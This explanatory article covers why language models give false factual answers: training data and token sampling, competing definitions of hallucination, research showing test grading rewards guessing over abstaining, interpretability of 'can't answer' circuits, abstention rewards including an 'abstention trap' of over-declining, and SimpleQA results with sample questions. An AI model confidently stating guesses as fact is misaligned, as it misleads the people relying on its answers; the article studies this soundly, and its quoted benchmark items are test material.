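# How reliable language models are as sources of fact: false answers, the effect of training-data order, and steering by users

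## How does a language model produce a factual answer?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Products such as ChatGPT let people chat with a language model, and people ask it questions they once took to a search engine or a reference book, including questions about other people. Almost a billion people use general-purpose AI systems in daily life, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. These systems answer in confident, well-formed sentences, some of which are false.

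In an invented example, a resident asks a language model about a town councillor, "Where did Councillor Joan Hale study?" Hale took a geography degree at Hull. Three short texts on the web mention where she studied. The biography on the council's website and one newspaper article correctly give Hull, while an older newspaper article wrongly gives Durham. Many people are, like Hale, public enough to appear in a model's training text but obscure enough to appear only a few times.

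### What training leaves behind

The process that produces the reply begins months or years before the question, when the developer collects text to train the model. OpenAI's help page *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three sources of training material: publicly available web pages, material from partner companies, and text that users, hired trainers and researchers provide or generate. The company removes duplicates and filters out material such as spam and sites that aggregate personal information. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* states that the resulting datasets contain trillions of tokens and may include some personal information. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the three texts about Hale survived the filtering.

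A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words, parts of words, or punctuation marks. In pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token. OpenAI's example is "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the guesses are close to random. After each guess, the training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly the parts of its network act on one another. Training lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes training runs that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

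Suppose the training text contains "Hale graduated from the University of Hull". The adjustment makes "Hull" a little more probable the next time similar words come up. When training reaches the older article, the same kind of adjustment makes "Durham" a little more probable. The text has no label showing which sentence is true and which is a reporter's mistake.

OpenAI's *Approach to data and AI* calls the company's models "learning machines, not databases". This is right in one important way, because the model contains no entry for Joan Hale that an engineer could open and correct. But the model can still repeat training text word for word, which is why OpenAI removes duplicates "to reduce the risk of repeating training data".

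After pre-training, a model only continues text. It might well follow the resident's question with more questions, as a quiz page would. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training. They train it on example answers, then reward outputs that human raters prefer. For tasks such as mathematics and code, they use automatic scoring, because a program can check the result. An answer about Hale's degree is harder to score, because a rater comparing two replies would have to look her up to know which one is right.

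### From the prompt to the sentence

A language model's weights are already fixed when a user asks it a question. The model uses the prompt, which is everything it receives before it answers, to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software then samples one token, meaning it draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Suppose the reply so far is "Joan Hale studied at the University of", and the model gives Hull 60%, Durham 30% and Leeds 10% (the figures are invented). Two users who ask the same question can then get different universities.

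Developers can make the probabilities more or less even with a setting called temperature, *T*. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. At *T* = 0.5, the three universities have probabilities of about 78%, 20% and 2%. At *T* = 0, the software always takes the most likely token.

Even with that setting, a model may not give the same reply twice. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is, and it can change the order of the sums. When two tokens are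 almost tied, the tiny difference that results can change which one the model chooses.

Each drawn token also affects the predictions after it. If the model draws "Leeds", it continues a text in which Hale went to Leeds, most likely with a subject and a year that fit. One unlucky draw can therefore lead to a whole sentence of consistent but false detail. Getting the same answer repeatedly doesn't show that it is true, because a model that gives Durham a 99% probability will produce it nearly every time, even if it is wrong.

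Many current systems generate a "chain of thought", a series of intermediate steps, before the visible answer. These steps become part of the text that the model continues, and they help most with problems that can be broken into parts. The model can use them to compare Hull with Durham, but they do not add a document about Hale.

### Answering from memory and answering from pages

With search switched off, the prompt contains only the developer's standing instructions, any earlier turns of the conversation, perhaps some saved notes about the user, and the resident's question. It includes Hale's name and title but nothing else about Hale. The model has to draw the rest of its reply from its weights, which is what answering from memory means. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature.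 The sample reply says that Haruki Murakami won for novels about alienation and surrealism. Murakami does write such novels, but Jon Fosse won the prize.

Retrieval puts documents into the prompt. According to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, its web search starts when the model determines from the prompt that a search is needed. The system runs the search and returns the results, and these two steps may repeat before the model gives a final answer. In the example in Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the query is "claude shannon birth date", the result is a Wikipedia page with its title and a date for the page, and the reply gives a date and place of birth with a link to that page. Anthropic's *Search results* explains that a developer can also skip the search and put passages directly into the user's message, each with its source and title.

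For the resident, the longer prompt might contain the query "Joan Hale councillor university", the council's biography and one of the newspaper articles. Another resident's prompt might contain different pages. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries, and can use the user's approximate location and saved memories to do so.

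The model still predicts one token after another, but its input now includes the sentence "She studied geography at Hull", which makes "Hull" far more probable. The weights still affect the prediction and can favour a different answer. Liu and colleagues accept that retrieval substantially reduces false answers to factual questions, but point out that even with perfect retrieval a model may misinterpret a page or fail to resolve a conflict between the page and what it learned in training. OpenAI tells its users that search results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises them to open the cited source.

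### Where an error can get in

The earliest source of error is the training texts. The article that mentioned Durham changed the model's weights to make "Durham" a more likely answer, and a short story about a fictional Joan Hale would have made a different answer more likely. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of research on fact-checking and language models, notes that models absorb inaccuracies and fiction during training without any explicit mechanism for telling true from false.

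A model's answers depend on which texts were selected for training and the order in which they were used, so the answers can be poor even when every text is accurate. A filter may have removed a council's biography as personal information. A newspaper may have printed a correction a week after the developer stopped collecting text. The model may have been trained on the wrong article late and the right one early, or the reverse. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that failures can arise even when the relevant information is in the training data, if the data gives it the wrong emphasis.

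Retrieving pages can also introduce errors. The search may return the older article and miss the biography, or it may find a different Joan Hale, a dentist who trained in Leeds. It may also return a page that somebody wrote so that search systems would pick it up.

The user's own words are also part of the prompt, and they may be wrong. "I know Hale went to Durham, but what did she read there?" contains a false premise, and the smoothest continuation is an answer that accepts it. Liu and colleagues give an example in which the user places Freedonia on the east coast above New York and asks for its capital. The retrieved document describes Freedonia as a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film with no real capital, but the sample reply still names one, "Freedstadt". A false premise can also affect retrieval, because the system may write it into the search query and so fetch pages that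 fit it.

### What counts as a hallucination

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". This definition is the one that matters to somebody who wants to know where Hale studied, because it depends only on whether the statement is true, not on how a falsehood came about. Three other errors can look the same as an invention on the screen, and each needs a different remedy.

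| Error | Reply about Hale | What lies behind it | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination in the narrow sense | "She studied at Leeds." | No text about her; Leeds is merely a likely word after "University of" | Abstention (declining to answer), or a source |
| Outdated answer | "Her only degree is from Hull." | True when the developer collected the texts; she has since finished a master's degree at York | A newer source |
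| Misread source | "She studied at Durham", with a link to the council's biography | The biography has Hull for her and Durham for her husband | A check of the reply against the page |
| Faithful copy of a false source | "She studied at Durham", with a link to the older article | The newspaper's mistake | A correction in the newspaper, or a second source |

Researchers disagree about which false answers count as hallucinations. In *HalluLens*, a set of tests for hallucination, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) judge a reply against the model's training data and prompt, not against the outside world. They call a reply an "extrinsic" hallucination if it is inconsistent with the training data and an "intrinsic" one if it is inconsistent with the prompt. If a model's knowledge ends in September 2023 and it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, its answer is out of date but is not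 a hallucination by this standard. A true statement can also count as a hallucination. In their example, a document claims that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars, and a user asks where the games took place according to that document. The reply "Paris" is correct about the world but is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document.

Their rule distinguishes between two replies about Hale that would mislead the resident equally. "Durham" from memory is not a hallucination, because an article in the training data supports it, whereas "Leeds" is a hallucination because nothing in the data does. An engineer needs that distinction to repair the model, but an outsider can rarely make it because developers disclose so little about their training data. Bang and colleagues address this by assuming that most advanced models have trained on Wikipedia, and by asking about things that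 do not exist.

Liu and colleagues try to combine the competing definitions of hallucination into one. They argue that an evaluator must first specify three things: a reference world *W*, which settles what is true; a view *V*, the part of that world available to the model; and a policy *P* for resolving conflicts between sources. The evaluator then splits the reply into separate claims. A function *T*(*x*, *c*) marks each claim *c*, given the input *x*, as true, false or unknown, and the reply contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. "Hale studied geography at Leeds" makes two claims, one of which is false, so it counts as a hallucination. Their opening example shows why the evaluator's choices matter. A passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries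 would call that a hallucination because it departs from the passage, while someone who studies general question answering would call it correct.

The scheme still requires judgement, as Liu and colleagues concede, because somebody has to decide how to split a reply into claims and which source to trust when sources conflict. But the evaluator must state those decisions, which helps readers interpret published error rates. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) observes that the choice of definition directly shapes what a test measures, so two rates based on different definitions are not comparable.

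### Why fluent wording is weak evidence

A person who talks easily and in detail about Hale's student years has usually met her or read about her. A language model can write fluently about them without having learned the facts, because good wording and correct facts depend on different things in the training text. OpenAI points out that spelling and matching brackets follow consistent patterns, so those mistakes disappear as models grow, but a model can't work out an arbitrary, rarely mentioned fact from patterns. Millions of sentences teach a model to put the name of a university after "studied at the University of", but only three texts can teach it which university Hale attended. Models tend to fill such gaps with a guess, which has to do with the statistics of training and how developers score their models.

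*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports an experiment that separated factual recall from fluency in Qwen2.5-7B, a small research model. The researchers searched for individual neurons (the small computing units inside the network) that respond to one particular person or thing. When they reversed the effect of such a neuron, the model became much worse at producing facts about that subject. It performed close to normally on other subjects and still continued the prompt fluently. In the opposite test, they activated the neuron at a neutral placeholder word, and for many subjects the facts became available again. The experiment shows that a model can lose its facts about a subject and still write fluently. The role of single neurons may not generalize, since large commercial models may well store facts in a more scattered way.

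OpenAI's researchers saw the same thing by looking only at a widely used chatbot's answers. They asked it three times for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers. It confidently gave a different title each time, and all three were wrong.

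## Why does a model state something false instead of saying it does not know?

The chatbot that gave three different titles for one dissertation could have replied that it did not know. But a model may still give a false answer when invited to admit ignorance. In a September 2025 preprint, Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech describe asking DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

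Kalai, Nachum and colleagues trace these false answers to two stages of a model's development. Pre-training produces a model that fills gaps in its knowledge with plausible text. The guessing survives post-training because developers compare models on tests that give no credit for saying "I don't know". The version of their paper that *Nature* published in April 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, added a test on four commercial models.

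### Writing is at least as hard as judging

The argument begins with the task of sorting finished statements into valid and invalid ones, which looks easier than writing them. A model that writes only valid statements must in effect reject every invalid one it could have written, so if sorting is hard, writing is at least as hard. The proof quantifies this relationship by using the language model itself as the sorter.

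Take all the plausible statements on some subject. Call the valid ones *V* and the errors *E*, and write |*V*| and |*E*| for how many there are of each. Half of the statements in the sorting test come from the training text, which the proof assumes to be free of errors, and the other half are an even random sample of *E*. The sorter accepts a statement if the model would produce it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, and otherwise rejects it. For any model,

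err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

where err is the share of errors in what the model writes, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of test statements that it sorts wrongly. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration. Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Here δ is the gap between two shares: how much of the training text lies above the acceptance threshold, and how much of the model's own output does.

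The factor of 2 comes from the ways the sorter can fail. If it accepts a false statement, that statement makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the sorter's. The sorter can also reject true statements because the model gives them too little probability. A calibrated model writes about as much below-threshold text as the training data contains. Very little of that text can be true, and the rest must be false, because there are only |*V*| true statements and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|.

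An example with birthdays shows how close the bound can be to the actual error rate. Suppose the training text doesn't contain a person's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the sorter rejects them all, including the right one, and is wrong on half the test. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero, and the formula gives 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model is actually wrong 364 times out of 365, also 99.7%.

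The bound is useful only where there are many more ways to be wrong than right. For a yes-or-no question |*V*|/|*E*| equals one and the formula gives no useful bound, so Kalai and his co-authors prove a separate theorem for multiple choice. The bound also needs a small δ, which they argue pre-training tends to produce. If a model systematically gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold, a simple rescaling would lower the average of −log *p* that training minimises. The proof assumes error-free training text, which favours the model because real text contains mistakes. It covers any method that fits probabilities to a body of text, not only those that predict one token at a time.

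Some errors come from how a model processes text rather than from missing facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. A model receives the word as a few tokens rather than as letters, which makes the letters hard to count. DeepSeek's R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and got the right answer.

### Facts that appear only once

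The number of birthdays that appear only once in a training collection gives an estimate of how many are missing from it. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species logged only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing, and Kalai and colleagues apply it to training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in that text, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

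This share, called the singleton rate, is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, each of which is a question with its answer. The rate indicates how much the text leaves out. The model may have memorised the birthdays it saw once, so the failures are on those it never saw, where nearly every guess is wrong.

The full theorem has correction terms. With a probability of at least 99%,

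err ≥ sr − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where sr is the singleton rate and |*E*| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays 2/364 is about half a percentage point. The next term depends heavily on the amount of text. With a billion examples it is another half a point, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of about 18.9% when δ is zero. With a million examples it is almost 12 points, and the guarantee shrinks to 7.7%. The floor can't be raised much, because the same theorem shows that some calibrated method makes hardly more errors than the singleton rate.

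Models rarely get the capital of a country wrong, since every capital appears many times in the training data. Kalai and colleagues name obituaries and town meeting notes as sources of one-off facts, and much of the writing about a councillor like Joan Hale would be in such documents. The theorem fits her birthday well but her university less well, because it assumes answers without any pattern, and a model can learn that a councillor in the north of England is more likely to have studied at Hull than at Heidelberg.

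A low singleton rate does not guarantee a correct answer. Models have invented many references, a familiar kind of hallucination, although few references should appear only once in the training data. Authors and publishers mention the same article repeatedly, on web pages, in CVs and in other articles' references. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does.

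Adding "I don't know" replies to the training text doesn't remove the floor on errors, even though the newer theorem counts them as valid answers. The earlier theorem, which Kalai and Vempala published in 2024, left out both questions and abstention, so it didn't cover an assistant that can decline to answer. People write "I don't know" where their own knowledge ends, and the model's knowledge ends in different places. A model that imitates them will abstain about as often as they do, but on the wrong questions.

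The theorem still allows a model to abstain. If a text answers 90% of questions and admits ignorance on 10%, and a model always abstains, then all of the model's output lies above the threshold but only 10% of the text does. δ is then 0.9, and the floor disappears. The theorem rules out only a model that closely matches the statistics of its training text and also makes few errors. Post-training can break the match, and Kalai and colleagues say that a well-behaved assistant should be poorly calibrated in this narrow sense. OpenAI's preprint reprints a chart showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training and much less so after reinforcement learning. The theorem is therefore about the pre-trained model, and a different explanation is needed for why the finished assistant still guesses.

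### Grading that rewards guessing

Most tests of language models reward guessing, because they give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". In June 2025 Kalai and colleagues looked at ten tests that were prominent on public leaderboards or in developers' own reports, and nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to an unhelpful reply and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations, so a guess may still score higher than "I don't know".

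One proposed remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in the question. The instruction is to answer only if more than *t* confident, because a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If *c* is the probability that the answer is right, the expected score for answering is *c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero exactly when *c* is greater than *t*.

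In the earlier example, the model gave Hull a 60% chance of being Hale's university. With *t* at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so if the 60% is accurate, answering "Hull" has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and the model should abstain. Under ordinary grading, the same answer has an expected score of +0.6.

| Confidence target *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score of "Hull" at 60% | Better choice |
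|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | +0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

(The preprint misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2; the *Nature* version has 3.) Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that several national exams have used. The new part is telling the model the penalty in the mainstream tests that developers already compete on. Kalai and colleagues argue that a separate hallucination test will be outweighed by a dozen others that reward guessing.

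Two of OpenAI's smaller models from 2025 swap rank depending on whether wrong answers are penalised. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, GPT-5-mini scores about −5 per hundred questions and o4-mini about −56. When told explicitly that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini guessed on nearly every question and was slightly more accurate than o4-mini, at 21.8% against 20.2%.

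In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran a larger comparison with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They tested each model with and without a safeguard, in which the model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. When the question didn't state the scoring rule, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy for all four models, for example from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. A developer trying to rank high on an accuracy leaderboard would therefore have dropped it. When the question stated the rule, the safeguard raised all four models' scores at every penalty tested, including zero. Without the safeguard, the models were overconfident even when told the penalty. All four scored below zero when a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, and would have scored higher by always answering "I don't know".

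It is less clear whether new grading would change how developers train models. The comparison shows which version of a finished model would score higher on a test, but it involved no training. Kalai and colleagues reply that test scores guide all of development, from the choice of data to the choice of algorithm. That is plausible, but by their own figures GPT-5-mini declined 63% of SimpleQA's questions. OpenAI released it while the leaderboards still penalised declining, so at least one developer was willing to give up some accuracy. Kalai and colleagues also grant that hidden scoring rules have some merit, because real users seldom state a confidence threshold. A model that abstains well when told the penalty may not do so when a resident just asks about Hale.

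Training on human ratings may add to the incentive that leaderboards create. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also argues that right-or-wrong grading makes it optimal never to abstain, and that training on human ratings rewards confident replies whether or not they are correct. If so, changing how public tests are graded would leave part of the problem in place.

### Signals for known and unknown names

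To say "I don't know" at the right moment, a model needs some internal sign of what it has and hasn't learned. The same paper claims that models have no mechanism for distinguishing their own ignorance from real ambiguity in a question. Researchers who look inside models have found signs of ignorance, but models often answer despite them.

In March 2025 Anthropic published a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models at the time, in its Transformer Circuits Thread. The researchers broke the model's internal activity down into "features", patterns that respond to a recognisable kind of content, and traced which features strengthened or weakened others. One test name was Michael Batkin, who isn't a known sportsman. When given the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without conversation formatting, the model continued with pickleball. In a conversation, it apologised and said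 it had no definitive record of him.

The difference came from a group of "can't answer" features, which appear to be active by default whenever the model is answering a user. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. A famous name such as "Michael Jordan" instead activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball". To check that these features cause the behaviour, the researchers changed them by hand. When they strengthened the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. It sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified" when they weakened the same features in the question about Jordan.

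This mechanism can fail when a name is only partly familiar. The researchers asked for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. The model had apparently recognised the name, which suppressed the refusal even though it could not supply a correct title. When the researchers weakened those features substantially, the model eventually declined to answer. It also declined when they asked about Josh Batson, a less prominent researcher, without weakening any features.

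Hale may be in Karpathy's position, because her name could appear in hundreds of council minutes and her university in only three texts. If the mechanism works in other models as it did here, a question about her is more likely to get a false answer than one about somebody who is not in the training data, because the model will recognise her name but lack the fact. This extrapolates from a few hand-picked prompts. Anthropic's researchers had to change the features by large amounts to get visible effects, and strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

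*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) later measured something similar on many more questions. It tested ten openly available models, all small by commercial standards, on three sets of 1,000 questions that mixed answerable and unanswerable ones. Just before each reply began, the researchers took the model's score for the most likely first word of an answer and subtracted its score for the most likely first word of an admission of ignorance. In 97.6% of cases, the model answered if the difference was positive and admitted ignorance if it was negative.

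The margin partly distinguished answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In a random pair with one of each, the answerable question had the higher margin 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. But the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision whether to answer to typically about 5% of the network's components. Those in earlier layers push towards an answer, and those in later layers push against it, often too weakly.

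Nguyen and colleagues found that the push to answer builds up first, whereas in Anthropic's account the model refuses by default and recognising a name removes the refusal. Both accounts may be right about their own cases, because Nguyen and colleagues used other models and a different kind of question, and a question can be unanswerable without containing an unfamiliar name. In both accounts, the model has some usable information about its ignorance but answers anyway. When Nguyen and colleagues amplified the components that favour abstention by a factor of up to 1,000, the number of unwarranted answers hardly changed. A small additional classifier that took the activity of all the relevant components as input chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own margin did.

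### Training that rewards abstention

If the information is there, a different reward during post-training might get the model to act on it. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing two rewards on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The right-or-wrong reward gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The three-way reward gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the confidence-target score with *t* at 0.5.

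The training method draws several replies to each question and makes a reply more likely if its reward is above the group's average. If a group consists of one wrong answer and one abstention, the right-or-wrong reward gives both −1, so neither is above the average and the model learns nothing from them. Under the three-way reward, the abstention is half a point above the average and the wrong answer half a point below, so abstaining becomes more likely. If the group also contains a correct answer, that answer has the highest reward and becomes more likely relative to the abstention. The three-way reward can therefore teach the model to abstain on questions it always gets wrong and to answer those it sometimes gets right.

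The table gives averages over four sets of factual questions that the models answered from memory. The last column is 100 minus the percentages of right and wrong answers.

| Model and training | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no extra training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Llama, right-or-wrong reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama, three-way reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
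| Qwen, no extra training | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| Qwen, right-or-wrong reward | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| Qwen, three-way reward | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

As Kalai and his co-authors would predict, the right-or-wrong reward raised accuracy by a few points, nearly eliminated abstention, and increased the number of wrong answers. With the three-way reward, Llama gave 5.7 fewer right answers per hundred questions than with the right-or-wrong reward, but also 42.8 fewer wrong ones. The three-way reward is therefore better for anyone who considers a wrong answer more than about an eighth as harmful as a right answer is useful.

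Rewards also worked better than training the model directly to say "I don't know". Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question, changed the question's label to "I don't know" if all 256 were wrong, and trained the model to copy the labels. Qwen's wrong answers fell to 11.3%, but it also learned to decline questions it could have answered, and its right answers fell to 9.8%, about half the share under the three-way reward.

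The three-way reward can also fail when a model is weak at the start of training. Such a model gets most questions wrong, so most groups contain only errors and abstentions, and abstaining earns the highest reward in each of them. *KARL* (2026) reports that a fixed reward of this kind can lead a model into an "abstention trap", in which it declines so often early on that it stops producing the correct answers it would need to learn from, and does not recover. Wei and colleagues saw no such collapse with their two models. The outcome seems to depend on how often the model is right when training begins, and possibly on other differences between the two studies.

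*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes the size of the reward for abstaining as a direct control on the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. *TIAR* (2026) describes a scheme from the same year that makes the confidence target part of training. The user sets the reward by stating a risk level *t* between 0 and 1, and abstaining earns 2*t* − 1 points. If a right answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, an answer with probability *c* of being right has an expected score of 2*c* − 1, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when *c* is greater than *t*.

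These experiments show that small models change their behaviour a great deal when the reward for abstaining changes, which partly answers the doubt about whether new grading would matter. They don't show that commercial developers would adopt such rewards because a leaderboard did, or that a model with a hundred times as many weights would respond the same way.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

The 2025 preprint applies the lower bound only to models fresh from pre-training. The bound therefore doesn't support several researchers' broader argument that language models will always hallucinate, which the title of Kalai and Vempala's 2024 paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, also suggests. OpenAI's counterexample is a system that never hallucinates. It has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, so it can give the chemical symbol for gold and add 3 and 8, and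 it replies "I don't know" to everything else.

The counterexample shows that a system can avoid falsehoods, but nobody would use such a system to look up a councillor. The harder question is whether a system can avoid falsehoods while answering as wide a range of questions as today's assistants. The preprint cites proofs by other theorists that, for broad classes of languages, a model which generalises beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. In practice, the choice is how much range to give up. In *TruthRL*, Qwen's wrong answers fell from 61% to 13%, but by then it was declining more than two-thirds of questions.

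A model that knows more can answer more questions, but not all of them. Kalai and colleagues point out that some questions, such as the date of an unlisted birthday, will stay unanswerable however large the model or good its search tool, and on those it can only abstain or be wrong. OpenAI's preprint adds that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing.

Abstention also can't remove an error that a model makes with high confidence. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that an incorrect answer need not come from random guessing. For example, models may repeat common human misconceptions. If most articles about Hale had copied the Durham mistake, a model could give Durham a probability of 95%. It would then answer "Durham" at every confidence target in the table above.

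## How often are answers from memory wrong?

To measure how often a model gives false answers, researchers turn off search, ask it questions whose answers they already know, and grade the replies. The most widely used test of this kind is OpenAI's SimpleQA, on which o4-mini and GPT-5-mini swapped ranks. A typical question is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno).

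### How SimpleQA works

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how trainers hired by OpenAI wrote the questions. Each question had to have a single answer that would not change over time and that somebody could have found by the end of 2023. The trainer also looked at replies from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one reply was wrong. A second trainer then answered the question independently. OpenAI kept it only if the two answers agreed and the trainers' sources came from at least two different websites.

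A SimpleQA score is therefore an error rate on questions that an OpenAI model had already answered incorrectly. It will be much higher than the error rate on the questions people usually ask.

Another language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted by comparing it with the reference answer. For a question about which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, "Wout Weghorst" is correct and "I don't know" is not attempted. A reply that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may also have scored is incorrect, however tentative the addition. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the grader on two.

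To estimate how many questions were faulty, OpenAI had a third trainer answer 1,000 of them. The grader marked 56 of these answers wrong. Half of those were due to mistakes by the grader or the trainer, and the other half to faults in the questions, such as ambiguous wording or reputable sources that contradict each other. This suggests that about 3% of the questions were faulty.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports further problems with SimpleQA. Haas and colleagues work at Google, whose models compete with OpenAI's. SimpleQA contains 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and so many questions share a source that removing the overlap cut the set by 28.5%. Haas and colleagues also removed near-duplicates, questions with conflicting sources, and questions whose source websites restrict AI developers' use of their pages. They balanced the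 topics and answer types, and kept 1,000 questions. One is "From which university did David Hibbett receive his Bachelor of Arts degree?", which is the kind of question the resident asked about Joan Hale.

They also changed how numbers are graded. The original grader rejected 8,333 as the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 because the reference answer was 8,282, while the new one accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Adding ranges like this raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions, so a two-point difference between scores from different graders means little.

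### Three measures, three rankings

Three measures are commonly used to summarise the grades. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The error rate is the share of attempted questions that it answers incorrectly. The abstention rate is the share of all questions that it declines to answer. The table shows all three for both versions of the test.

| Test and date | Model | Accuracy (%) | Wrong, of all questions (%) | Abstention rate (%) | Error rate among attempted (%) | Who tested it |
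|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, Nov 2024 | GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 61.4 | Its developer, OpenAI |
| SimpleQA, Nov 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 55.5 | OpenAI, a competitor |
| SimpleQA Verified, Sept 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 | 44.1 | Its developer, Google |
| SimpleQA Verified, Sept 2025 | GPT-5 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 5.4 | 46.2 | Google, a competitor |
| SimpleQA Verified, Sept 2025 | GPT-4o | 34.4 | 62.6 | 3.0 | 64.5 | Google, a competitor |
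| SimpleQA Verified, Sept 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 45.9 | Google, a competitor |

(OpenAI's paper gives GPT-4o an accuracy of 38.0% on attempted questions. That can't be right, because it is lower than the model's accuracy on all questions. The paper's other figures give 38.6%, which is the basis for the 61.4% here.)

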